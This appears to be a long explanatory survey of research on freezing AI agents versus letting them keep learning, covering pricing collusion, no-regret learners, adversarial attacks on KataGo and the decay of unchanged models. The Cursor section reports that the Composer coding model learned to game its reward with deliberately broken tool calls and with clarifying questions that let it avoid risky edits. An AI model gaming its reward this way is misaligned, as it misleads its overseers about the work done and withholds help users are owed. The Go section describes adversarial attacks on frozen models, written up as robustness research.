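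Brown and MacKay find higher prices and profits for both firms whenever the products are substitutes and prices are strategic complements. Each firm would still prefer to be the fast one, and the table doesn't determine which of them will be. Demand is also constant in the model, so speed only helps a firm respond to its rival. Brown and MacKay acknowledge that the benefits of adapting to changing demand could keep firms at equal speeds. In the example with two updates, customers pay 10% to 20% more than the competitive price.

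### A frozen rule that reacts quickly

A frozen agent, whose weights, memory, prompt and tools are fixed, can still change its price in response to what it observes. If its rule is to charge 2% less than the cheapest competitor, its price may change throughout the day while the rule stays the same.

In *Pricing with algorithms*, Lamba and Zhuk (2022) study two sellers whose algorithms react to each other almost instantly but can be replaced only at random, infrequent moments. In the simplest version, each seller can charge either the competitive price or the monopoly price. Suppose seller A's algorithm always charges the competitive price. Seller B does better with an algorithm that copies A's price than with one that always charges the competitive price too. B loses nothing by copying while A is stuck at the competitive price, and once A can replace its algorithm, A's best choice is to start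 at the monopoly price and copy B. So permanent competition isn't an equilibrium. With more than two possible prices, both sellers still earn more than the competitive profit in every equilibrium that Lamba and Zhuk consider.

*Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing* (Brown and MacKay, 2025) models a market in which only one firm has a fast pricing algorithm, and separates the algorithm's speed from the firm's commitment to it. A period is the time between the rival's price changes, and speed is the share of that period left after the algorithm reacts. If the algorithm can reprice every 15 minutes and the rival every hour, speed is 0.75. Commitment is the probability that the firm cannot replace its algorithm at the start of a period, multiplied by the weight the firm puts on the next period's profit. Ordinary collusion is impossible because the rival cares only about its profit in the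 current period.

In the paper's numerical example, a firm sells 1 − 0.75*p* + 0.5*r*. The table lists the algorithmic firm's price and profit first and its rival's second.

| | No commitment | Full commitment |
|---|---|---|
| **No speed advantage** | Prices 1.00 and 1.00, profits 0.75 and 0.75 | Prices 1.14 and 1.05, profits 0.76 and 0.82 |
| **Instant reaction** | Prices 1.05 and 1.14, profits 0.82 and 0.76 | Prices 1.93 and 2.15, profits 1.21 and 0.76 |

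Commitment alone makes the algorithmic firm a price leader, as in the first worked example. It raises its price but cannot reward or punish the rival, which undercuts it and takes most of the gain. Speed alone makes the algorithmic firm the follower, and it undercuts its rival.

With both, the algorithmic firm can dictate terms. It charges 1.93 if the rival charges 2.15, and otherwise switches at once to its own best response. The rival's best lower price is 1.14, which earns it 0.76, the same as it earns by charging 2.15. Without commitment, the algorithmic firm would break this rule, because once the rival charged 2.15 it could cut its own price to 1.38 and earn 1.44 instead of 1.21, and the rival would expect it to do so.

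Two firms that colluded perfectly would each charge 2 and earn 1. The algorithmic firm therefore earns more than its share of a cartel's profits, and customers are worse off than under a cartel. With full commitment, the firm earns more than 1 once its speed is above roughly 0.5, so it doesn't need to react instantly. At speeds below about 0.4, however, the rival earns more than it does.

The rival need not understand the rule. Brown and MacKay also simulate a rival that knows nothing of the algorithm and moves its price in whichever direction has been raising its profit. The algorithmic firm now uses a simpler rule, charging a fixed percentage of the rival's price. When the rival tries a price cut, the algorithm cuts too, so the rival gains few customers and estimates that buyers don't care much about price. With instant reactions, the rival's price climbs to 1.73. The model's equations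 imply that the algorithmic firm then charges 1.60 and earns 1.07, against 0.87 for the rival. With a speed of 0.7, prices settle after about 20 periods.

Freezing an agent's weights, memory and prompt while letting it reprice in real time could therefore be very profitable in a market with slower rivals. The freeze would stop the agent from adapting, but customers could still face prices above the competitive level, which is one of the harms that co-adaptation can cause.

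### Why a platform owner may prefer unequal speeds

Online marketplaces can control how often sellers change prices and which pricing software they use. Brown and MacKay consider a platform that earns a commission on two sellers' profits but also gives some weight to consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers are willing to pay and what they pay. They ask what speed and commitment the platform would choose for one of the sellers.

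If the platform values consumers at least as much as profits, it allows neither speed nor commitment, and the sellers compete as usual. If it values consumers half as much as profits, it gives one seller a speed of 0.23 and a commitment of 0.71. If it values only the sellers' joint profit, it chooses a speed of about 0.8 rather than 1, because the most extreme coercion raises the rival's price so much that total profit falls.

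The platform chooses differently if it has a stake in one of the sellers. If it cares only about the algorithmic firm's profit, for example because it also sells its own products, it gives that firm full speed and full commitment. If it favours the slower seller, it gives the algorithmic firm commitment but little or no speed. A marketplace could thus make it safe for some sellers to be slow, but its reasons may have nothing to do with stability or customers' interests.

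### Fixed play against a learning algorithm

Leader-follower models usually assume that the follower knows what the leader has committed to, but a learning rival can find this out from experience. The theory describes such a rival by its regret, the gap between what it earned and what it would have earned by always playing the single action that turned out best. A no-regret algorithm guarantees that the average gap per round shrinks to zero as play goes on.

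Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, proved that a player facing a no-regret algorithm can secure almost the full leader's profit per round by repeating one fixed strategy, which may be a random mixture of actions. The player takes the strategy a leader would choose and tilts it slightly so that the learner has a single best response. Any other response then lowers the learner's payoff by a definite amount, so a no-regret algorithm can choose one in only a vanishing share of rounds. The proof requires that each of the learner's actions be useful against some strategy. The result also applies to the long run, so a freeze must last long enough for the rival to learn the fixed strategy.

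The result qualifies the last section's warning about zero-sum games. In these games, the leader's profit equals the ordinary equilibrium profit, and Deng and colleagues show that no strategy, fixed or changing, earns more than this against a no-regret learner in the long run. In matching pennies, an agent frozen at an even coin toss breaks even on average against any opponent. An agent frozen at 60% heads loses an average of 0.2 per round, on stakes of 1, to an opponent that notices the bias. Freezing is therefore dangerous in such games when the agent has a predictable bias or when the game changes. If an attacker invents a new technique, a mixed strategy that was safe against the old techniques may no longer be safe.

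In some other games, a player gives up profit by staying fixed. Many common learning algorithms favour the actions with the best average record so far. Deng and colleagues construct a game in which no fixed strategy earns more than 0 per round against a learner that replies optimally. Against a learner that favours the best average record, however, a player earns about 1 per round by using one action for the first half of the game and another for the second. The reply that would hurt the player most earns the learner so little in the first half that the learner avoids it throughout the second, even though it has become the learner's best response. A frozen agent can't set such a trap, and could presumably fall into one if it has a long memory of past results. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026) shows, however, that finding the most profitable sequence of actions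 against a given learner can be computationally hard.

In pricing, fixed play can help both sellers. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) studies a market where all customers buy from the cheaper seller and no price can exceed 1. If both sellers use learning algorithms of the common type just described, prices fall to almost zero. A seller that instead fixes a single price does no better, because its learning rival settles just below that price and takes every customer.

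But if that seller fixes a *distribution* of prices and draws a new one at random each round, both earn a substantial profit. In a simplified version with continuous prices, the frozen seller charges more than *p* with probability *c*/*p*, for prices between *c* and 1. A learner charging *p* therefore sells with probability *c*/*p* and earns *c* on average, whatever price it picks in that range. A tiny adjustment to the distribution makes a price just below 1 the most profitable for the learner. The frozen seller then wins the customers whenever its draw is lower, and earns *c* ln(1/*c*) on average. This is largest when *c* is 1/*e*, and each seller then earns about 0.37.

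Arunachaleswaran and colleagues find nearly the same profits numerically when prices move in discrete steps, with buyers paying about 0.74 on average. They also prove that the arrangement can be an equilibrium if the learner has a stronger guarantee, no swap regret, meaning it could not have done better by replacing one of its actions with another wherever it was used. Neither seller can then gain much by switching to any other algorithm. The frozen seller's price never responds to its rival, so it can't serve as a threat. In this market a firm can freeze alone and stay profitable, while its customers pay higher prices.

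*Revisiting the Bertrand Paradox via Equilibrium Analysis of No-regret Learners* (2026) shows that some pairs of no-regret learners also sustain high prices, even though neither learner is frozen.

### Finding a strategy worth freezing

All these gains depend on choosing the right strategy before the freeze. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (2025) measures the loss from a worse choice as Stackelberg regret, which is how much less a player earned than the best fixed strategy would have earned against a rival that replies optimally. In the price game with demand at 1.2, the outdated price of 0.714 earns 0.625 per round and the best fixed price would earn 0.643, so the Stackelberg regret is 0.018 per round.

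To work out the best fixed strategy, a firm has to know how its rival will respond, which usually means knowing the rival's costs and customers. It can try to learn this by experiment, but that may take very long. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023) gives an example in which the number of rounds needed grows exponentially with the number of actions when the rival uses a common learning algorithm. The firm must also keep changing its own behaviour while it experiments, so it can't freeze its strategy until it has finished.

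The guarantee is weaker against more than one rival. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) describes a game with two learners in which the committed player earns strictly less than the leader's profit. No-regret learners can settle into correlated patterns of play that are worse for the leader than the ordinary equilibrium among followers that the usual calculation assumes. A firm that freezes its agents while several competitors keep adapting theirs therefore can't rely on the two-player result.

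### Fixing the goal instead of the behaviour

A firm can also commit by changing what its agent tries to achieve. In *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, Kolumbus and Nisan (2021) study firms that each give a no-regret agent some information, such as the firm's production cost, and then let the agents compete. The agents keep learning throughout, and only this initial information stays fixed.

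In their quantity-competition example, each firm's true cost is 1/2 per unit and the market price is 1 minus the total quantity. If both report the truth, each earns 1/36. If firm 1 tells its agent that the cost is only 3/8, its agent produces more, the other agent learns to produce less, and firm 1 earns 1/32, which is the leader's profit in this market. But the other firm can also underreport its cost, and in equilibrium both report 2/5, both agents overproduce, and each firm earns 1/50. This is another prisoner's dilemma, because each firm tries to lead and both earn less than if they had reported the truth.

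The same method works in the price game from the start of this section, except that the firm overstates its cost instead of understating it. If firm 1 tells its agent that each unit costs 0.089 when the true cost is zero, the agent settles on the leader's price of 0.714. When demand then rises to 1.2, the agent raises its price to 0.848 and the firm earns 0.643. This is almost exactly what it would earn by committing to a new price, and more than the 0.625 it would earn with a frozen price. If both firms strategically choose the costs they report to their agents, each earns 0.463 at the original level of demand, compared with 0.444 if both tell the truth, and customers pay more.

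A firm that wants only the commercial benefit of commitment can therefore fix the goal in its agent's instructions and leave memory and weights free to change. This keeps the agent up to date but does not stop co-adaptation, so the profit from commitment gives a firm little reason to freeze its agent in the way that would make it safer.

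## Simulations: fixed agents against agents that keep learning

The leader in the last section could calculate which behaviour to freeze, but a developer of trained agents usually has to freeze whatever behaviour training produced. Simulations show how well such behaviour performs once a rival starts to learn from it. Most use pricing games with two sellers, though the most thorough attacks on a frozen agent were in the board game Go.

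### Trained pricing agents at different speeds

Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, separate what an agent learns before deployment from how fast it learns afterwards. They trained 500 pairs of Q-learning agents in a simulated market until each pair's pricing settled. This produced 1,000 policies, each a rule for setting a seller's next price based on both sellers' last prices. They matched policies that had not trained together and let each one continue learning at a rate of 0.5, 0.05 or 0.005. At 0.005, each new result moves an agent's estimate of a price's value half a percent of the way towards the latest evidence.

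Two measures describe a policy before this second stage begins. Let *V*(*s*) be the discounted profit a policy earns when play starts from the price pair *s* and neither side learns. Averaging *V*(*s*) over all possible starting pairs gives one number for each side.

- **Paired cooperativeness** is the two averages when a policy plays against a given partner, such as the one it trained with.
- **Cooperative robustness** is the two averages when a policy plays against a rival that best responds to it. If the rival has several best responses, Luo and colleagues use the one that leaves the policy with the least.

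Cooperative robustness in effect tests freezing, because it measures what a fixed policy earns against a rival that has learned everything about it. If the rival's average profit is high and the policy's is low, the rival is exploiting the policy. If both are low, the two sellers end up at competitive prices. If both are high, the policy can stay fixed and still share high profits.

A small example with the repeated prisoner's dilemma shows why this matters for the choice of learning speed. Tit-for-tat copies the other player's last move, and the best reply to it is to cooperate. Win-stay, lose-shift repeats its last move after a good result and changes it after a bad one, so a player that always defects can exploit it every second round. Luo and colleagues gave each strategy a slow and a fast learning rate and simulated the pairings. In the equilibrium they found, both players cooperate.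 The win-stay, lose-shift player updates its strategy, while the tit-for-tat player keeps its own because it is robust and has nothing to gain from learning.

The pricing experiments follow the same pattern. The table gives each strategy's average profit after 10,000 rounds against an opponent drawn at random from the ten strategies in the experiment. Profits are scaled so that 0 is the competitive profit and 100 is the monopoly profit.

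| Policy at the start | Learning rate 0.5 | Learning rate 0.05 | Learning rate 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seldom collusive | 39.4 | 33.1 | 28.0 |
| Collusive but exploitable | 41.0 | 36.1 | 32.6 |
| Collusive and robust | 39.7 | 37.9 | 37.5 |

A seller that learns 100 times more slowly loses about 2 points if its policy is robust and about 8 if it is exploitable. Among collusive policies, exploitable ones therefore gain the most from large learning rates, because the seller can correct the policy before a rival takes full advantage of it.

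When both sellers have the same costs, one equilibrium has both using the exploitable policy at the fastest learning rate, with profits about 70% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. In another, sellers choose that combination about half the time and otherwise use robust policies, mostly at the two slower rates. When one seller has lower costs, the high-cost seller always picks the slowest rate, the low-cost seller picks it 91% of the time, and collusion largely disappears. Two sellers can thus both choose to learn slowly without any agreement, and in this case their doing so doesn't raise prices for customers.

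The slowest agents in this game still learn a little, so none of them is fully frozen. The game also assumes that each seller knows its rival's costs.

Luo and colleagues ran a smaller version with GPT-5 mini, whose weights stayed fixed. The agents started with different records of past play. Some were told to adapt by predicting and best responding to the other seller, some were told to choose a strategy that would survive a best-responding rival, and some were given neither instruction. The most profitable agent had the adaptive instruction and a record of play against tit-for-tat, and scored 36.8. An agent with the same instruction but a record of play against a copy of itself scored only 14.5. These scores are much less certain than those for Q-learning because the games lasted 50 rounds with four possible prices, but they suggest that the contents of a frozen agent's memory can matter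 as much as whether its instructions tell it to adapt.

### Meeting a rival the agent did not train with

Luo and colleagues also observed that when two Q-learning agents trained with different partners are matched without further learning, they can earn less than they would by charging the competitive price. Each has learned to respond to its old partner, and those responses may not suit the new one.

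Arslan, Kim and Xiao (2026), in *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents*, measured a similar loss. They trained pricing agents in fixed pairs, froze their policies and swapped the partners. On a scale where the gap between competitive and monopoly profit is 1, average profit fell by 0.18. It fell by 0.33 where the agents could see each other's prices and hardly at all where they could not. The test doesn't separate the effect of adapting to one partner from the effect of meeting any stranger. In either case, a policy frozen while it works well against today's rival may do worse against a new entrant.

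Neither side was learning in these matches. In *Beyond Human Intervention*, Grondin, Charpentier and Ratz (2025) studied what happens when only one side stops learning. They first trained two Q-learning agents that tried random prices less and less often, and varied how quickly one of them stopped doing so. The agent that kept experimenting longer earned more, because it was still learning after its rival's behaviour had stopped changing.

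In a second experiment, a newcomer competed against an incumbent whose pricing policy was already trained and fixed. The newcomer used a neural network and learned from 4,000 observations of the market before it started and from the 400 most recent observations. Whenever its profit fell below a threshold, it drew more often on the recent data. The newcomer quickly learned to exploit the incumbent. When Grondin and colleagues changed its goal to include the incumbent's profit, it quickly reached a collusive outcome.

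They then made the incumbent charge a price just above the competitive level for a while. The newcomer cut its price at once, kept learning, and adjusted again when the incumbent went back to its old policy. An older kind of agent did worse in a comparable test by Grondin and colleagues. When they permanently set one trained seller's price just above the competitive level, the other seller cut its price by too little and lost most of its customers.

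The incumbent's change of policy was scripted, so the experiment does not show how the newcomer would fare against an incumbent that also learned. Grondin and colleagues present the profits in charts without giving numbers, so it is hard to say how much profit the incumbent lost by being rigid.

Simple fixed pricing rules can also do well against a learner, as the first section noted. *How language model agents reshape price competition* tests a rule that raises its price one step after a sale and lowers it one step when there is no sale. A language-model agent began matching this rule's price in period 3, both reached the highest allowed price in period 21, and they split the profit almost equally. The agent captured most of the profit against another rule, which always undercuts the last price. Both rules were frozen and predictable, but only the first made high prices profitable for both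 sides.

### Choosing learning settings before the market opens

In Luo and colleagues' game, slow learners start with useful training. Carissimo and colleagues ask which learning settings two firms would choose if their agents had to learn while competing, with the losses from every mistake counted. Each firm picks a learning rate, a rate of random experimentation and a discount factor, which determines how much weight the agent gives to future profit. Each setting has ten possible values, so a firm can choose among 1,000 combinations. They simulated all one million pairs of combinations, 40 times each, over 40,000 rounds in a market where the cheaper seller gets every customer.

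The simulation produced a single equilibrium, in which both firms choose a learning rate of 0.12, an experimentation rate of 28% and a low weight on the future. Prices are noisy and only slightly above the competitive level. The chosen learning rate is the second-lowest of the ten on offer, which did not include zero. When both agents hardly learned or experimented, prices drifted towards the competitive level and each firm could have done better with other settings.

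The most profitable pairs instead combined a fast learner that experimented often with a slow learner that experimented little. The slow learner earned more, partly by exploiting the other's random prices. But the firm with the fast learner has no reason to accept this role. These pairs are not equilibria, so Carissimo and colleagues argue that the firms would have to coordinate their settings to reach them. The result also doesn't isolate the benefit of a low learning rate, because the two agents differed in experimentation and patience as well.

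The number of updates a language-model agent makes is a poor measure of how fast it adapts. *How language model agents reshape price competition* tested one deployment in which a model revised its plans and price distribution only once every 25 periods. The model still took 71% to 72% of the total profit against each of four standard algorithms that learned from the results of every period. These figures are averages over ten runs of 2,000 periods.

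The language-model agent found profitable prices just below its rivals' while they were still experimenting. It could change its prices substantially at each revision, whereas the standard algorithms learned little from each result. Markets made up only of algorithms that learn from their own profits needed between 100,000 and 10 million periods to settle. A rule that limited only the frequency of updates would therefore have classified the language-model agent as slow, even though it adapted faster. This supports the proposal by Hammond and colleagues to limit the size of updates as well.

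This advantage depends on the opponent. The study also tested a language-model agent that revised its price every period against algorithms that used the rival's visible price to calculate what every other price would have earned. One such algorithm took 71% of the profit over 300 periods. That result comes from one illustrative run, and the two language-model agents differed in more than their update schedule, so the study does not measure how the 25-period interval alone affected profit.

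### Agents that can see each other learn

A learning agent can also try to predict how its rival will change. Hutter (2021), in *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents*, let agents see each other's decision rules so that each could calculate the rival's next learning step. Each agent chose its own step partly to benefit from the rival's change and partly to influence it. Hutter varied how large a step each agent assumed its rival would take, a setting he calls the opponent learning rate. The agents' own learning rates were always equal.

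In a prisoner's dilemma where each agent gets 30 for mutual cooperation and 10 for mutual defection, ordinary learners ended up defecting, while agents that anticipated each other mostly cooperated. Raising one agent's opponent learning rate from 1 to 3 while the other's stayed at 1 gave it no advantage, and the average payoffs were 29.4 and 29.6. Hutter describes this as "no arms race", referring to how far ahead an agent looks. The experiment does not show that a firm could safely update more slowly than its rival or stop updating altogether.

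The same change made a large difference in the game of chicken, where each player wants to drive straight while the other swerves, and both do worst if neither swerves. The agent set to 3 earned 33.0 on average, and the agent set to 1 earned 9.8. Looking further ahead was not always better, since an agent set to 3 beat one set to 10 by 39.4 to 1.0. With a second learning method, the winning agent moved towards driving straight whatever the other did, which left the other to swerve. An agent frozen at "straight" from the start might achieve the same against a rival that keeps learning, but two such agents would crash.

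Competing firms rarely have the access these agents had. To calculate a rival's next learning step, a firm would need to know the rival's current policy, learning method and payoffs.

### Frozen Go programs

Go offers a harder test of a fixed agent, because it is a zero-sum game and the best programs play far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available program. They assumed that its weights stayed fixed, though KataGo could still search possible continuations before each move.

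The attackers trained a second program only on games against a frozen copy of KataGo, so it learned to beat KataGo without learning to play Go well. The program could also query KataGo's network while planning its moves. The first successful attack made KataGo pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead. This attack won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, and training it took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

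Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early and trained the attacker again. The new attacker exploited a different weakness, in which KataGo lets its opponent capture a large group of stones that forms a ring. It won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman strength, but amateur players could beat it. Training it took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The attack also worked against other Go programs that the attacker had never trained against, and human experts learned to use it without a computer's help.

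KataGo's developer kept training the program, and from December 2022 the training included positions that resembled the ring attack. Later networks defended well against the original attacker. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then trained new attackers against the updated networks. The table combines their results with the earlier ones. All these versions of KataGo searched enough positions to play at a superhuman level.

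| KataGo network | Attack | Positions searched per move | Games the attacker won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 97% |
| May 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | New "gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024 | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones, and the rules then forbid it to recapture. The developer added positions from this attack and from a retrained ring attack to KataGo's training in February 2024, but the May network, the most recent one that Tseng and colleagues tested, still lost more than half its games to the next attacker.

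They also ran their own arms race. In each of nine rounds, the defender trained against a frozen attacker, and then the attacker trained against the frozen defender. The first section called this turn-taking timescale separation. Each new defender soon beat the attacker it had trained against in more than 95% of games, and it usually beat the earlier ones too. But the last attacker won 42% of games against the last defender even when the defender searched 65,536 positions per move. A separate attacker, with no access to the earlier defenders, won 81% of games against the last defender when that defender searched 512 positions per move, using less than 5% of the defender's computing power. Replacing KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer didn't remove the weakness either.

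The experiments support the conclusion that updating a program helps protect it but does not make it safe. Freezing the program leaves a known weakness open to anyone who has learned to exploit it. An update blocks the known version of the attack and makes attacks less reliable, but an attacker can find another version with a fraction of the effort. The advantage lasts only until someone retrains against the update, and neither study measured how long that would take in live competition. A developer of a fraud detector or security agent could gain time by denying attackers a copy to practise on, but the attacks that carried over to other Go programs suggest that secrecy gives incomplete protection.

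### What the simulated sellers lack

Like the learning-rate model in the second section, the pricing experiments hold costs, demand and product quality constant, so they can't estimate what a firm would lose as its frozen agent fell behind. But they also understate the disadvantages of updating, because simulated updates cost nothing to test, never break the product and never create legal liability.

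Another problem is how long the agents take to learn. According to Luo and colleagues, the best-known experiment on collusion between Q-learning sellers needed about 1.5 million rounds, which would take a shop that changed its price every 15 minutes about 43 years. Luo and colleagues ran 10,000 rounds, or about three months at that rate, which is closer to how long a firm might freeze an agent. Grondin and colleagues point out that a firm whose agent lost money during a long training phase might go bankrupt or replace its managers before the agent learned anything useful.

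Unlike the simulated firms, managers can also end a freeze that is losing money, buy a different system or compete through advertising. More fundamentally, as Carissimo and colleagues point out, researchers don't know which pricing algorithms companies actually use. Researchers can use simulations to identify conditions under which a fixed agent loses and to explain how it happens, but they can't use them to predict what share of its revenue a particular company would lose.

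### Changing the rules for everyone

A marketplace could reduce co-adaptation without asking any seller to stop learning, for example by changing which agents meet. Arslan and colleagues tested this in an experiment with a preregistered main hypothesis and analysis. Four agents traded in two-seller markets. In one condition, each agent kept the same partner for all 8,000 rounds. In the other, the simulated platform regularly re-paired them at random. Each agent had a small language model attached, but a Q-learning table set the prices.

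Agents with permanent partners earned more in all 20 matched comparisons. Averaged over training, the difference was 0.27 of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit (95% confidence interval 0.20 to 0.35). A simpler learner without the language model showed the same effect in 25 more sets of runs.

Permanent partners pushed prices up even in the half of the conditions where agents couldn't see their rival's prices and so couldn't punish a price cut. In those conditions, the difference in profit reached 0.52 by the end of training. Where prices were visible, it had shrunk to 0.15, too small to distinguish from zero. Arslan and colleagues made this comparison after seeing the data, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

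One possible explanation is that two agents that always meet learn from the same run of events. If one tries a high price and sales go well, the other also earns more and raises its estimate of how well its own current price works. Their estimates can drift upwards together without either agent responding to the other's prices. Pairing the agents with new partners breaks up this shared history. Follow-up tests were partly consistent with this explanation but did not establish it.

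Some language models with fixed weights behaved similarly. Two Qwen2.5 models adapted only through a record of recent rounds in their prompts. They earned more with permanent partners when the prompt left out the rival's price. Mistral-7B and OLMo-2-7B charged high prices in both conditions, so re-pairing them made no difference.

Because re-pairing applies to every seller, no seller falls behind its competitors by accepting it, though all of them lose the extra profit. Re-pairing is possible only where a platform assigns trading partners. Two petrol stations on the same road will keep meeting whatever a regulator does, which is one reason authorities have turned to rules on the timing of price changes. Arslan and colleagues do not claim that re-pairing would work with deployed pricing tools or in markets with more than two firms, and they did not model what it would cost.

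Firms may also try to influence which rules a regulator chooses. In *The Poisoned Apple Effect*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) simulated a market in which a regulator sets the rules, then two players, Alice and Bob, each choose a language model to act for them. The payoffs came from a dataset of more than 580,000 decisions by 13 models in bargaining, negotiation and persuasion games. The rules determined what the players knew about each other, how they could communicate and, in most of the games, how long they could play.

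In the main example, Alice and Bob bargain over how to divide a sum, and the regulator wants the division to be as equal as possible. With four models available, the regulator chooses a market in which Alice gets 0.49 and Bob 0.50, which scores 1.00 for fairness. Alice then releases a fifth model. If the regulator kept the same rules, she would use the new model and fairness would fall to 0.976. The regulator therefore switches to another market, where fairness is 0.990 and neither player wants the new model. Alice now gets 0.52 and Bob 0.46. Releasing the model benefits Alice even though nobody uses it, because its availability changes which market the regulator chooses.

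Shapira and colleagues simulated more than 50,000 such situations. In about a third of those where a new model helped one player and hurt the other, neither player used the model. A developer could conceivably release a fast-learning agent for a similar purpose, to make the regulator abandon a rule on updates that favours slower ones. The study did not test rules of that kind, and its regulator could calculate how both players would respond to every set of rules, which a real regulator could not. However, when the simulated regulator kept its old rules after a release, the outcome moved further from its goal in roughly 40% of cases.

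## What AI products in use show about the cost of standing still

The products in the last section's simulations never changed, so a frozen agent could lose money only by setting the wrong price. A company that sells an AI agent can also lose customers because the world has changed and the agent no longer suits it, or because a rival's agent has improved. Companies that sell coding assistants face both risks, and one of them, Cursor, updates its assistant's weights several times a day.

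### A coding agent that learns from its users

Cursor trains a model called Composer for its coding agent. Much of the training takes place in simulated coding environments, but as Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a simulation reproduces the programmer's computer far better than it reproduces the programmer. Cursor therefore also trains Composer on real use, through reinforcement learning. In this method, a model receives a numerical reward for what it does and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a high one. One cycle has five steps:

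1. Cursor collects billions of tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) from users' interactions with the current version.
2. It converts users' responses into rewards.
3. It calculates how the rewards should change the model's weights, and updates them.
4. It tests the new version, partly on its own benchmark, CursorBench, to check that nothing important has become worse.
5. If the results are good, it releases the new version and starts again.

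Cursor keeps each cycle to about five hours so that each version can learn from its own interactions rather than an older version's. Training on an older version's data is harder and more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps. Releasing a new version only once a month would slow the learning, because Cursor would have to train on such data or make far fewer updates.

Cursor measured the benefit for Composer 1.5 with an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users. The agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and waiting times fell by 10.3%.

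These gains are modest. If users had been keeping 80 of every 100 edits, they would now keep about 82. The figures also don't show how much a company would lose by skipping one update, because Jackson and colleagues do not say how many updates separated the versions, how long the test lasted or how many users took part. Each update contributed about 0.016% if the gain in kept edits took a month of updates every five hours, or about half a percent if it took a single day.

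The test also compared Cursor only with itself, so it doesn't show whether users would have left for a rival if Composer had stayed the same. Cursor also sells access to other companies' models, so a user who stopped using Composer might keep using Cursor.

Through frequent updates, Composer also learned two ways to avoid penalties without helping users. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid tool calls, such as a broken request to read a file or run a command, so Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail to avoid a negative reward. Cursor then began counting broken calls as failures. Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, since it received no penalty for code it had not written. Cursor noticed this change through monitoring and altered the reward; otherwise, Composer's rate of editing would have collapsed.

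Jackson and colleagues argue that real users expose such tricks better than a benchmark does, because a model that cheats on a benchmark just gets a higher score. But people were already using Composer while it learned these tricks. A developer that skips updates misses some improvements and avoids some faults, and the A/B figures come from a case where updating worked.

Cursor's pace of updates may also become harder to keep up. Most users now respond within an hour of a suggested edit, but Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work on longer tasks in the background, with users returning every few hours or less often. Feedback would arrive less often, though each response would cover a complete result. A company that updated its agent less often than every five hours would then probably lose less than it does today.

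### Agents that change their memory

The best-known personal agents seem to learn mainly by remembering. Muse, which can send emails, book travel and negotiate for its user, learns from conversations and can forget specific things on request, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026). Users can opt out of having their interactions train Meta's models. The announcement doesn't mention changing the weights of an individual user's agent. That would fit a design in which the agent's memory of each user changes continually, while the weights change for everyone when Meta releases a new model.

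ChatGPT also adapts through memory. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a background process that reviews a user's past conversations and rewrites a store of memories about that user. A few months after introducing this version of the memory system, OpenAI launched its own personal agents, called Dots. It is unclear whether the agents' weights change with use.

Freezing memory would make such products worse almost at once. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user mentions being in Singapore and later asks for takeaway food at home. With an outdated memory, ChatGPT recommends restaurants in Singapore. A firm that freezes only the weights avoids this problem, so it probably loses less by freezing. But its agents can still co-adapt through what they remember, as the GPT-4 pricing agents studied by Fish and colleagues did through their notes.

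### How quickly unchanged models decay

An unchanged model tends to become less accurate as the world changes and its training data goes out of date, whether or not it has competitors. Vela, Sharp and colleagues tested 128 pairs of models and datasets in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (2022) and found that most of the models got worse with time. Newer studies measure how much accuracy a company can recover by retraining, and the amounts differ widely between industries.

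Advertising models, which predict how likely a user is to click on each ad, can decline within days. Ploshkin, Stepanov and colleagues (2026), in *X-split Argus*, held the weights of one such model fixed while still giving it each user's latest activity. They measured the decline over only four days, during which the model's accuracy advantage over the production system shrank by about 0.05 percentage points a day. That advantage was 0.81% in the main comparison, so it would disappear after about 16 days if the decline continued at that pace. They now update the weights daily.

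The Russian company Yandex uses a large model to summarise each user's history and a smaller one to combine that summary with recent events. In *Long-History User Transformers for Real-Time Ad Ranking*, Ovchinnikov, Smirnov and colleagues (2026) compared the effects of old summaries and old weights. Using summaries that were five days out of date reduced the models' accuracy gain by 0.38 points. Using a six-month-old version of the large model reduced it by 3.40 points.

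The production design gained 11.7 points in a related test on search ads, so six months without retraining might erase a little over a quarter of the benefit. In a live test, the system raised search advertising revenue by 2.26%. If revenue fell in proportion to accuracy, which Ovchinnikov and colleagues did not test, Yandex would lose roughly 0.7% of that revenue by keeping the old weights.

Both studies suggest that fresh information does not fully make up for old weights. But they share two authors and concern the same business, so they are not independent evidence about AI products in general.

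Fraud detection also declined, and retraining recovered only part of the loss. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) tested a fraud detector over four successive periods using the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of the detector's alarms that were correct with the share of frauds it caught. The unchanged model's score fell from 0.27 at the start to 0.20, and the best retrained model scored 0.22 in the last period.

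Some of the retrained model's advantage may come from better training data rather than fresher data. The model was trained on data from the third period, but it also did better in the first period (0.30 against 0.27), where freshness could not have helped.

Retraining can make a model worse. *Systematic Evaluation of TabPFN-TS and Chronos-2 for Zero-Shot Heat Load Forecasting* (2026) evaluates heat demand forecasts from 2021 to 2024, with retraining whenever a shift in the data was detected. Retraining improved average performance every year and cut one model's error from 30.0% to 19.3%, but two other models got worse.

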